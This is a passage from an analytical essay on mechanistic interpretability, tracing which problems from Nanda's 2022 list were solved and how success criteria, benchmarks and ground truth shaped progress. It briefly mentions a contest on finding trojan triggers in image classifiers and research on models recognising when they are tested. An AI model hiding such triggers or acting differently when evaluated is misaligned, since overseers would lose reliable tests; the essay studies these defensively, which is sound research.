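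The list also includes small versions of the task. Row 3.18 is about training a tiny attention-only model on a simplified form of it, row 3.19 is about whether such models always learn the same method, and row 3.22 is about a three-layer model. All three rows are blank, so researchers have a fairly detailed account of this behaviour in GPT-2 Small but no recorded one for the toy models. The toy versions may have become less interesting once the larger model had an explanation, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that size decides which problems get solved.

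### Facts, board games and sums

Factual recall (row 2.7) is harder because it has no useful rule. Earlier research had found roughly where language models store facts, and Nanda asked whether anyone could narrow this to particular heads or neurons. The spreadsheet links to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva and colleagues, 2023), which studied models far larger than GPT-2 Small and described three stages. First, when a model processes a name, its early layers add many facts associated with that name. Information about the question then moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads extract the relevant fact.

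This explains how a fact moves through the model, but not how the early layers turn a name into the right facts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later focused on one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, because it needed a narrow task to study how a model stores facts in superposition. This gives researchers groups of names that the model should treat alike. But an athlete's name doesn't imply the sport, so the model has to memorise each pair, and it may contain no shorter method for researchers to find.

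The rules of Othello supplied good labels for Othello-GPT (row 3.20), after some confusion about which labels to use. The network's input is only a list of moves, but anyone who knows the rules can work out which pieces are on the board after each move. Researchers can then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the state of each square from the network's activations. The first team to study the network labelled squares as black, white or empty, and linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead labelled squares relative to the player about to move, and linear probes then worked very well. When they changed how the network represented a square, its predicted moves changed accordingly.

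The board's contents were certain from the start, and both ways of labelling them were correct, but only one matched how the network stored them. Row 3.20 is still only partly closed, because being able to read the board from the network doesn't explain how its eight layers calculate the board from the moves.

Row 2.37, on two-digit addition in larger language models, most clearly shows the risk of using a small model to answer a question about a large one. The toy transformers cited in the spreadsheet receive each digit separately and handle carries between columns, but many language models read a two-digit number as a single token, so their input has no separate columns.

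Researchers who studied real language models found other methods, but they disagree about which ones the models use. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced the answers to a sparse set of neurons that each implement a simple heuristic. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the inputs and boosts the answers that fit it, and together they usually produce the right result. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that three mid-sized models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, using a version of the Clock method from modular addition.

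The two accounts may partly overlap, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number could be a heuristic in one and part of a rotation in the other. They also come from different models and methods. But neither account describes columns and carries, so studying toy networks didn't answer Nanda's question. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, even though they agree on the correct sums and can test as many as they like.

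### What a small model contributes

Size does matter among ARC's second-largest-number networks, whose explanations go from full to probably full to partial as the parameters increase from 10 to 432. The task and the standard stay the same, but the lists also grow from two numbers to ten, so the larger networks solve a harder version of the task.

A small network mainly makes exhaustive checks practical. ARC could examine all six regions of its smallest network by hand, and Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate circuit in their XOR networks. This advantage disappears quickly as networks grow. Adding a few neurons to the XOR networks vastly increased the number of possible interpretations, and ARC needed more than brute force at 32 parameters.

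The number of possible inputs can matter as much as the number of parameters. Nanda could run his modular addition network on every possible input, although it was about 500 times larger than ARC's 432-parameter network. ARC's network accepts any ten real numbers, so it can't be run on every possible input.

Very small networks may be harder to explain in one respect, because a network with few neurons for its task presumably has to use each of them for several purposes. That makes it difficult to describe one neuron without describing the others. Keane found that disabling almost any part of the 432-parameter network badly hurt its accuracy, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could ignore more than half of the neurons in the layer they studied. Larger networks have more room to keep functions separate, but they can also have backup heads that hide the effect of disabling a part. Training wider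 networks on the same ten-number task and applying ARC's test to them would help separate these effects.

Researchers can also have a small network and not know what to look for in it. Anthropic's team could inspect every weight in its digit classifiers but had no independent description of a 7 to compare the features with. Wang and colleagues studied a model thousands of times larger, but they could start from a simple rule about repeated names and look for heads that carried out parts of it. Even a rule doesn't always help that much. The obvious program for finding the second-largest number keeps track of the top two values and their positions, which gives no reason to expect a spiral.

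## What difference did a clear success criterion make?

ARC's 432-parameter network shows how a strict success criterion can keep a problem open long after it would have counted as solved under a looser one.

The 20 coded problems can't show whether a clear criterion helps, so comparing problems with and without a target researchers could check is more useful.

### Five tests, from loose to strict

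The table ranks five common tests roughly by how hard it is for a wrong explanation to pass. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible story | Whether a description seems to fit | 18 of a neuron's 20 strongest texts contain dates |
| Predicted activations | How well the description predicts a neuron's activity | Activations of 0, 0, 4 and 8, predicted as 0, 2, 4 and 6, give 82% |
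| Faithfulness | How much of a behaviour survives when only the circuit is left running | The model favours the right answer by 4 points, the circuit by 3.3, and an empty circuit by 0.5, which gives 80% |
| Causal scrubbing | How much performance survives when everything the explanation calls irrelevant is resampled | Accuracy falls from 100% to 91%, and guessing gives 10%, so 90% survives |
| Proved bound | The lowest accuracy the network could have | At least 95% of 16,777,216 possible inputs are right |

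A plausible explanation can fail when tested on other texts. For example, row 6.37 of the 2022 list is about neurons that seem to respond to one thing in Python code or web text alone, but respond to several things across both.

Predicting activations is harder because the description also has to fit the texts that barely activate the neuron. In the example, the four activations average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 44. The squared prediction errors add up to 8, so the description explains 1 − 8/44, or 82%, of the variation. Real descriptions usually do much worse. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short descriptions written by GPT-4 explained more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%.

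Faithfulness is about a circuit, not a single neuron. If m is how strongly a network favours the right answer, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

In the example this is 2.8/3.5. A high score means the circuit contains the parts that matter, but the score doesn't test claims about what those parts do.

Causal scrubbing does test such claims. Suppose the claim is that an attention head in an addition network encodes only whether the units column produces a carry. A researcher can run 47 + 85 with the head's output taken from 36 + 19, where the units also produce a carry. If the claim is right, the answer should still be 132. If the head also encodes the units digit, the answer may change. Measuring faithfulness wouldn't reveal this difference, because the whole head stays in the circuit either way.

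Unlike the first four tests, which depend on a sample of inputs, a proof covers every input, including any rare ones on which the explanation fails.

### Proving that a network finds the maximum

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. This is a slightly longer version of the task in row 3.5, which is to find the minimum or maximum of two integers.

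The networks use a simple method in which the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 12 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 10. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

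By most standards in the field, this would be a finished explanation, but Gross and colleagues also used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They first proved that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type, then ran it by computer on each network's weights. As in the proofs about group composition, the calculation uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

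The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ possible lists. It gives the network's exact accuracy, but it is long and requires no understanding, so Gross and colleagues judged each proof by its length as well as its bound on accuracy. They estimated length by the number of arithmetic operations and measured the understanding behind a proof by how many values it leaves unexplained.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
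|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | About 140 trillion | About 1 billion |
| Check simplified lists | 95.3% | About 34 million | About 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | About 2 million | About 8,000 |

The second proof relies on the structure of the network. The head mixes together what it copies from each position, so if the network outputs 20 for simpler lists like 20, 5, 5, 7 and 20, 9, 9, 7, it must also output 20 for 5, 9, 20, 7. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. Since order hardly matters, it can also assume the worst order for each list without losing much.

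The third proof uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and barely on which number comes last. It can therefore treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for that group. This makes the proof about 16 times shorter, but the guarantee drops by 25 percentage points.

Some of this loss comes from assuming several worst cases that can't all happen together. Suppose one term in a sum is 10 − y, the other is y, and y can be 0 or 10. The sum is always 10, but each term can be as low as 0, so adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. The third proof avoids much of this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before finding the minimums. Without that step, its guarantee would be only 34.9%.

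The bounds also reflected how well the explanation fitted each network. Proofs that treat attention as depending only on size gave better guarantees for the networks where that was closer to the truth, even though they were equally long. A proved bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, whereas setting the leftover parts to zero had made them seem not to matter at all.

The method is hard to extend to larger networks because small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of the resulting errors, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that random errors often have no short explanation for why they don't build up in this way. ARC's test for AlgZoo avoids the problem by requiring an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee. Gross and colleagues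 also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, so the strictest test here confirmed an explanation that looser methods had already found.

### Detecting heads and finding circuits

Rows 6.18 to 6.20 of the 2022 list, on automatically detecting known types of attention head, have a target that is easy to check. To find induction heads, Nanda suggested giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. A head that puts 90% of its attention there on average is clearly an induction head, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens would put about 1% there. Three head-detection problems have entries in *Card View for COP*.

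Rows 6.13 and 6.47 are about automating the search for circuits. The card version shows nothing for either, but researchers published a substantial answer about four months after the list came out. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method called ACDC. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour and write the prompts. ACDC then starts at the model's output and works backwards, testing one connection at a time:

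1. Replace what passes through the connection with its value from an altered prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones, using a standard measure called KL divergence.
3. Remove the connection permanently if the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 0.05, for example, ACDC would remove a connection if doing so raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.21, but not if the divergence rose to 0.32.

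Other researchers had already worked out by hand how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types.

Conmy and colleagues also scored ACDC over a range of thresholds, running it once with KL divergence and once with a measure of how well the circuit does the task. A score of 1 means that ACDC perfectly separates the connections in the accepted circuit from the rest, and random choices would score about 0.5.

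| Behaviour | Score with KL divergence | Score with the task measure |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a Python function's documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The task measure probably did worse because a circuit can score higher on it than the full model. The model contains heads that hurt its performance, such as those that lower the correct name's score in indirect object identification. Optimizing for task performance removes these heads, even though they are part of how the model works. Both measures are clear, but doing well on the task doesn't show that a circuit behaves like the model.

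Conmy and colleagues also warned that the accepted circuits probably included some unnecessary connections and missed more important ones, so a method could score low because the accepted circuit was wrong. The correct circuits were known for certain in two small Tracr networks, and ACDC recovered both perfectly, but only when it replaced values with zeros. When it used values from altered inputs instead, it scored 0.20 on one of them.

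Researchers can also use a known circuit to check newer tools. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, tested cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, on the same task of choosing a later year. The tool found relevant features, including several that promote large numbers. But the neurons in the earlier circuit adjust to the starting year, whereas one of the tool's most influential features would promote 62 even when the war started in year 90 of the century. Without the earlier circuit, researchers would have had no reason to look for this difference. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

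### A shared benchmark

By 2025, researchers had proposed many ways to find circuits, and each paper tended to use its own test. *MIB* provided common tasks, models and scoring rules, along with a private test set that made it harder to tune a method to the answers.

Its main score for circuits is based on faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers. Each method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The score is the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, weighted by the gaps between sizes, so lower is better. If every circuit recovered 90% of the behaviour, the score would be 0.1. The score penalises circuits that outperform the model as well as those that underperform it, which fixes the fault in ACDC's task measure.

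The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from the model's gradients instead of testing connections individually. The table compares this method with random circuits.

| Task and model | Random circuits | Best overall method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object identification, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
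| Multiple-choice questions about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Harder school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The science questions have correct answers but no textbook algorithm, and the model has 8 billion parameters. So a clear criterion can support measurable progress without a small model or a known algorithm to check against. However, this progress is in locating a circuit, which can be scored without knowing what the circuit computes. Solving most of the explanatory problems in the 2022 list requires that knowledge.

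A good score may not mean that a method finds the true circuit, either. In *MIB*, testing each connection individually gave the best result for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02 on a scale where lower is better. *MIB* also includes a network of the InterpBench kind, trained to follow a chosen circuit, so a method can be scored on whether it picks the right connections. On that score, where higher is better, the same method got 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random choices. This could partly be because the method is slow and the researchers ran it on fewer examples.

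*MIB*'s second set of tests comes closer to explanation. A researcher proposes a variable that the model might use, such as the carry in addition, and says where the model stores it. To test this, the researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the stored value with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

Results for the carry were poor, no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B and at best a 65% match in Llama 3.1 8B. The models may have no carry variable, which would agree with the research on row 2.37 that found other methods of addition in language models. The test worked better on multiple-choice questions, where the proposed variable was the position of the right answer. A method that used the proposed explanation to learn where to look averaged 77% across Llama's layers, compared with 66% for selecting individual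 neurons and 58% for selecting sparse autoencoder features.

Other teams could then compete on the same terms. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects each helped to find circuits. Methods that allowed non-linear representations improved substantially on the earlier results for locating variables.

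This suggests that a clear criterion helps, but it rarely appears without some form of ground truth. Induction heads are easy to detect because their behaviour has an exact definition, and Conmy and colleagues could score ACDC because people had already found circuits by hand. In such cases the criterion comes from some kind of known answer, so its effect is hard to separate from that of ground truth.

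### Features without an answer key

Rows 4.25 to 4.36 are about finding features in real models, and row 4.38 is about better measures of polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several unrelated things. Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so nobody can say what share of them a method has found. Measures of polysemanticity are also hard to check, because that would require neurons whose meanings are already known.

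Work on sparse autoencoders largely replaced work on these questions. Nanda later added a note to *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, saying that this work "substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here". According to *What are polysemantic neurons?*, Chris Olah of Anthropic described superposition as "primarily an engineering problem", while others, including Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical about how useful sparse autoencoders would be. Many researchers then tried to build better autoencoders, which also requires a criterion for judging whether one autoencoder is better than another.

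The obvious measures of an autoencoder are how accurately it reconstructs a model's activations and how few features it uses at once. An autoencoder can do well on both without finding meaningful features, so researchers added indirect tests, or proxies. *SAEBench* (2025) collected many of them. In one, a language model describes a feature and then predicts when it will be active. Another checks whether a handful of features is enough to identify, for example, a text's language.

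Some earlier tests had used models trained on chess or Othello, where the rules provide a list of features to look for, such as which squares are occupied. But that list might not match the features the model uses. For example, a test that looked only for "black" and "white" squares in Othello-GPT could penalise an autoencoder for finding the network's relative labels.

Synthetic data avoids this problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, with some of the hierarchy and overlap that researchers expect in language models. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on them and checked whether the proxies gave higher scores to the ones that had recovered more of the true features.

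Detecting properties from a few features was a fairly good proxy for how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones. For single known features, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, depending on how many features the test could use. But with 16 features, accuracy was above 99% for almost every autoencoder, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another proxy, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few features damages one classifier but not related ones. At its standard setting, its correlation with the match to the true features was about zero.

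The tests on a real language model were also discouraging. Chanin trained four similar versions of one kind of autoencoder, three times each from different random starting points. On many of the proxies, a different version scored best in each round, so a researcher who ran such a comparison only once would probably be reporting a chance result.

Other researchers asked whether sparse autoencoders were useful, which doesn't require a list of true features. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni, Nanda and colleagues in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly negative results on a safety-related detection task in 2025 and made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

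The DeepMind result is important because the team compared autoencoders with a simple alternative on a task people cared about, and changed what it worked on when the result was disappointing. The result doesn't show that the features were false, since an autoencoder could describe a model's features correctly and still lose to a classifier trained directly for the task. The questions in rows 4.25 to 4.36 therefore remain unanswered, although researchers now have much better evidence about one proposed tool.

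### A clear test of the wrong thing

The main objection to demanding clear criteria is that researchers may solve whatever problem the score happens to measure. Spurious correlation removal, one of the proxies in *SAEBench*, shows how this can happen.

The idea behind it is sensible. A researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which all the doctors are men, so that the classifier confuses profession with gender. The researcher then removes the autoencoder features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. If the autoencoder has separated the two concepts properly, removing a few features should be enough to remove the bias.

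Chanin tested this on his synthetic data and included a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features. At the standard setting, where the test removes ten features, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features, autoencoders that matched the true features better tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). In a real language model, the 500-feature score also fell as the autoencoders were trained, which would imply that training made them worse.

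Two people could apply this test independently and agree on which autoencoder was best, but still be wrong. Optimizing an autoencoder for the score might even move it further from the true features. With a vaguer aim, such as "find interpretable features", someone could at least have objected that the winner looked worse.

However, Chanin could discover the fault only because the test was a fixed calculation, which he could run on a case with a known answer, repeat with different random seeds and watch during training. If researchers had instead judged whether the features looked sensible, a perfect autoencoder could have lost in the same way, and nobody would have had a number to question. Researchers likewise found the fault in ACDC's task measure because they could compare the resulting circuits with the accepted ones.

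I find this reply mostly convincing, but it depends on someone doing the check. About 14 months passed between the release of *SAEBench* and Chanin's audit, and researchers could have chosen designs using a misleading score during that time. The check also requires a case where the answer is known. Chanin couldn't run two of the six proxies on his synthetic data, because one needs features that a language model can describe in words and the other needs a real model whose answers can be changed. If either of these proxies also favours the wrong autoencoders, this kind of check won't reveal it.

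## Could precedent, effort and selection explain the pattern instead?

Known answers make explanations easier to check, but they may not be why the algorithmic problems have ten entries and the toy language models have none. Many algorithmic problems also resembled earlier projects, were graded as easy and suited beginners. Small finished projects are also easy to report.

### Precedent

Nanda described some problems as nearly copies of finished work. Problems 3.3 and 3.4 follow his modular addition project, and 2.18 could reuse existing code. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* links to a document for 2.18 and a partial solution for 3.4, but has no answer to 3.3 or to 3.23, another close copy of the modular addition project. If copying were the main route to a quick answer, more of these problems should have answers there.

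A broader count gives a similar result. Of the 94 rows in the first three categories, 24 build directly on one of three earlier projects: indirect object identification, modular addition or Othello-GPT. Four of those 24 (17%) have entries, as do 12 of the other 70 (17%). Row 3.11, on training one network on several tasks, could go in either group, and moving it to the first changes the figures to 20% and 16%.

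Precedent could still matter more loosely, as an example to follow. Modular addition was a worked example of explaining a whole network, and anyone training a network to sort lists could adapt its code. Nanda knew of nobody who had reverse engineered a neuron in a one-layer language model, so people who tried row 1.1 had no such example. But they didn't have to train the toy language models, because Nanda had already trained and released them. A precedent can also suggest the wrong method. Nanda wondered whether five-digit addition would use the Fourier method from modular addition, but Quirke and Barez found that the network worked column by column and carried digits.

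### Difficulty

Nanda's difficulty grades alone might predict the outcomes. The table below counts entries by grade, with grades taken from the spreadsheet because it keeps ranges such as B-C.

| Grade | Toy language models | Circuits in the wild | Algorithmic problems | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No rows | 2 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 12 |
| B | 0 of 16 | 2 of 17 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 44 |
| C | 0 of 1 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 18 |
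| D | No rows | No rows | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| A range | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 18 |

The grades contain some information. Half of the A problems have entries, compared with 16% of the B problems and 11% of the C problems. No toy language model problem has a plain A, which may partly explain why that category did so badly.

But the B problems did much better in the algorithmic category than elsewhere. If their five algorithmic entries had landed at random among the 27 B problems about algorithmic or toy language models, the chance that all five would be algorithmic is

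C(11,5) / C(27,5) = 462 / 80,730 ≈ 0.006

Leaving out the tentative entry for row 3.11 raises this to 0.019, and merging near-duplicate rows as before raises it to about 0.035. So the gap remains among problems with the same grade, but the evidence for it is modest.

An A grade wasn't enough to ensure that a problem had completed work either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the filterable version of the list, gives an A to 25 problems about learned features, such as finding neurons that respond to LaTeX commands. The card version shows no completed work for any of them. It omits about six of the later entries, but even if all six were for different problems in this group, only 24% of the group would have entries.

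It is also unclear whether difficulty is a rival explanation. Nanda's "easy mode" label already reflected known answers and tiny models, and his grades probably do too. If a problem is graded B instead of C because its algorithm is known, comparing it only with other B problems hides the benefit of knowing the algorithm.

### Effort

Newcomers did much of the recorded work. The answer to row 3.1 came from a hackathon, as did one of the links for row 2.2, and the web address for row 3.4 refers to a university course's final project. Nanda also promoted the list to newcomers. He described his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* as "in part an ad" for the list and recommended algorithmic problems as a good place to start.

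The sign-ups roughly measure where people put their effort. In the next table, a row counts as started if it has a sign-up or completed work.

| Category | Rows | Started | Completed work | Completed, as a share of started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 13 | 10 | 77% |

The share of problems with completed work is the share that people started multiplied by the share of those that they finished. For the algorithmic problems, this is 39% × 77%, or 30%. People started only 4% of the toy language model problems, which is one problem. Even if people finished toy problems as often as algorithmic ones, one start would lead to an average of 0.77 completed problems, so zero isn't surprising.

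The spreadsheet mostly shows that almost nobody signed up for the toy problems, not that people tried them and failed. We therefore can't use it to judge how hard the problems were to finish, which is probably the most important qualification to the pattern.

The count of starts is imperfect because people who give up quickly have little reason to add their names. The reader who loaded a one-layer model and felt lost shows how this could happen. Others sign up for much more than they finish. One volunteer's name appears beside five problems about small models of superposition, but only one of those, row 4.1, has a linked answer, and somebody else wrote it.

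A known algorithm might lead to more answers partly because it attracts people to the problem. A beginner can see what to do with "sort this list" and may choose it for that reason, whereas "look for evidence of composition" (row 1.11) is hard to begin. The spreadsheet can't separate this effect from that of Nanda's encouragement, since both would lead more people to start a problem.

Who works on a problem matters, as well as how many people do. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn solved both of Casper's challenges within a few months, but Casper reported that several others who attempted them got stuck. The challenges had the same known rules for everyone, so a fast solution may reflect who happened to take up a problem as much as the problem itself.

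### Reporting

A notebook about finding the larger of two numbers is easy to enter in the spreadsheet as completed work, but someone who spends a month browsing neurons may learn a lot without producing anything that feels finished enough to submit.

This probably makes the gap look larger than it is, but underreporting alone is unlikely to explain all of it. Seven of the 23 toy language model problems would need to have unrecorded answers to match the algorithmic problems' rate of 30%, and some published answers to the algorithmic problems are also unrecorded. Underreporting and the shortage of starts together could still account for much of the gap.

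### Comparing similar problems

The three properties usually occur together, so few of the 20 coded problems have just one. Problems 1.1 and 5.10 have only the small network, and 2.2, 2.37 and 3.20 have only the known algorithm. The closest comparisons for size are pairs of problems about the same behaviour in different networks.

| Behaviour | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Row 3.8, grade B: closed | Row 2.37, grade C: partly closed |
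| Indirect object identification | Row 3.18, grade B: no entry | Row 2.18, grade A: has an entry |
| Continuing repeated sequences | Row 3.16, grade B: no entry | Row 2.11, grade B: no entry |

A programmer could write down a rule for each behaviour, so the problems within a pair are roughly matched on having a known algorithm. The smaller network did better on addition and the larger one did better on indirect object identification. Nanda's grades match the results better than size does. The problem with the easier grade did better in the first two pairs, and the two problems with the same grade had the same result.

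The three pairs weaken the case for model size as an independent cause, but they are too few to prove much, and the comparisons aren't well controlled. For row 2.18, people could reuse existing code on existing models, while for row 3.18 they had to design a task and train their own models.

Pairs that differ only in having a known algorithm are harder to find. Rows 1.1 and 1.19 both concern toy language models, but row 1.19, on continuing names that are split into different tokens, has a known algorithm, and row 1.1, on explaining a single neuron, doesn't. No problem in that category has an answer yet, so we can learn very little from comparing the two without more attempts.

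### Changes of interest

Some problems may have stayed open because researchers stopped wanting the answers. Two later lists show what happened to the topics.

Apollo Research published 46 project ideas in 2024, about half of them on sparse autoencoders and related tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey, Nanda and others, has the same title as the filterable table. The review organises the field around methods and uses rather than particular networks to explain.

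| Topic in the 2022 list | Apollo Research, 2024 | Review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | Explain a whole small model | No separate section |
| Circuits in the wild | Explain known behaviours to a higher standard | A case study of circuit discovery |
| Algorithmic problems | No projects on explaining such networks | No separate section |
| Superposition | Improve and test sparse autoencoders | Better ways to divide a network into parts |
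| Techniques and automation | Tools and public benchmarks | Validation, benchmarks and automation |

No one had completed any work on toy language models, but Apollo Research kept the topic and asked better questions about it. One project was to write Python code for every simple pattern researchers could find in a small model, then compare the code's performance with the model's. That comparison provides a measurement, which "look for interesting neurons" does not. Another project was to explain how a transformer uses the first token to predict the second. The algorithmic category, which had the most answers, disappeared as a set of problems to solve. Researchers may have dropped it because they had already learned what they wanted, or because they never cared much about its answers.

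The review also argues that single neurons aren't natural units for explaining a network because they often respond to several unrelated things. Eight of the 23 toy problems are about understanding neurons, so researchers who accepted this argument had a good reason to leave them unanswered. The argument explains less about the next 14 problems, most of which compare models of different depths or types.

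### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, argued for a larger change. Over the previous year, the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it considered directly important for making artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks) go well. It wanted to measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for a later safety goal.

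It also recommended starting with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying complicated ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, had worked better there than more complex methods.

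Google DeepMind still supported some curiosity-driven research, but warned that it can draw people into long, unproductive detours. It advised researchers to start in a setting that is likely to be useful, limit the time they spend exploring, and then check their findings on a proxy task. This approach relies heavily on a clear test but doesn't require a small model or a known algorithm. By this standard, explaining how a network sorts four numbers would have little value unless it helped with something else.

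Defenders of ambitious interpretability reply that researchers often can't tell in advance what understanding will be useful for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and could then consider only plans that might work within ten years. This is a reasonable objection to demanding an application for every project, but Newton and Darwin are examples selected for success. We hear much less about people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

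*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, criticizes how the pragmatic approach measures success. The approach compares interpretability methods, which require extra work to look inside a model, with simpler methods that skip this work. The essay argues that the surviving projects will be those that beat the simpler methods, even if they produce little understanding. It urges researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

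The criticism is weaker when the goal is to control a model today. If steering works, an engineer has no reason to prefer a complicated method that works less well. The criticism is stronger when the goal is to understand the model. For example, a proxy task based on the modular multiplication networks' answers wouldn't have given anyone a reason to look for the simpler description using exponents.

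### The streetlight criticism

Casper raised a related concern in 2023 when he called much of the field's progress "streetlight interpretability", after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If researchers mostly choose networks that their methods can explain, even a long list of successes is weak evidence of how well the methods would work on other networks.

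Selection could have affected the results from the 2022 list at three stages. Nanda chose problems on which he expected newcomers to make progress, newcomers chose from his list, and those who finished something decided whether to report it. People at each stage had reasons to prefer small, well-defined problems. The list can therefore show which of its problems people answered, but not how often the same methods would succeed on problems that weren't chosen for convenience.

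Casper wanted future challenges to use realistic models. His next planned competition involved image classifiers with trojans, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Entrants had to produce images that helped people identify the triggers for 12 trojans. The score to beat was 49% on multiple-choice questions with eight options, where guessing would give 12.5%. The competition still had known answers and a clear test, but it didn't require a toy network.

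A commenter replied that toy problems are still useful because more people can work on them, each attempt takes fewer resources, and researchers can isolate one difficulty at a time. They especially suit new methods that aren't yet good enough to justify a large investment, and researchers can discard those that don't scale. Casper answered that toy problems, cherry-picked tasks and a lack of scalability had all contributed to the field being relatively unproductive.

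The commenter seems right about testing methods, since Chanin's synthetic data exposed faults that would have been very hard to prove on a language model. But researchers can discard methods that don't scale only if someone tests them on larger models. Casper's concern is stronger when people treat an explanation of a toy network as evidence about a large one, as with the toy addition networks listed under row 2.37.

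### Does quick closure mean a problem was valuable?

A quick answer is therefore poor evidence that a problem was valuable. Nanda rated excitement separately from difficulty and starred the problems he found most exciting. Permuting lists and taking a minimum or maximum both have entries, though he starred neither. Two problems he did star, building a toy version of indirect object identification and explaining how memorisation works, have no entries.

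A slow or missing answer isn't evidence that a problem is valuable, since researchers may have ignored it because it is boring, badly posed or no longer relevant. A problem solved early can still be valuable. For example, finding a maximum is trivial, but Gross and colleagues used it to test whether researchers could turn an explanation into a proof.

A commenter on Apollo Research's list then suggested using the same kind of network to study feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. An autoencoder with as many features as there are possible numbers should learn roughly one feature for each maximum. A larger one should split these features, for instance by how many times the maximum appears in the list. Hardly anyone needed to know how a transformer finds the largest of four numbers, but already having a good explanation of the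 network lets researchers make such specific predictions.

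## How do AI research agents fare on interpretability tasks?

Research agents are language models that plan, write and run experiments over many steps, using tools such as a Python interpreter. Since 2025, researchers have given them many of the tasks from the 2022 list that people had worked on, including finding features and explaining circuits. Agents often do well when they are given a score to improve or a known answer to recover, but there is much less evidence that they reach correct explanations when nobody knows the answer.

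### Finding a feature for a concept

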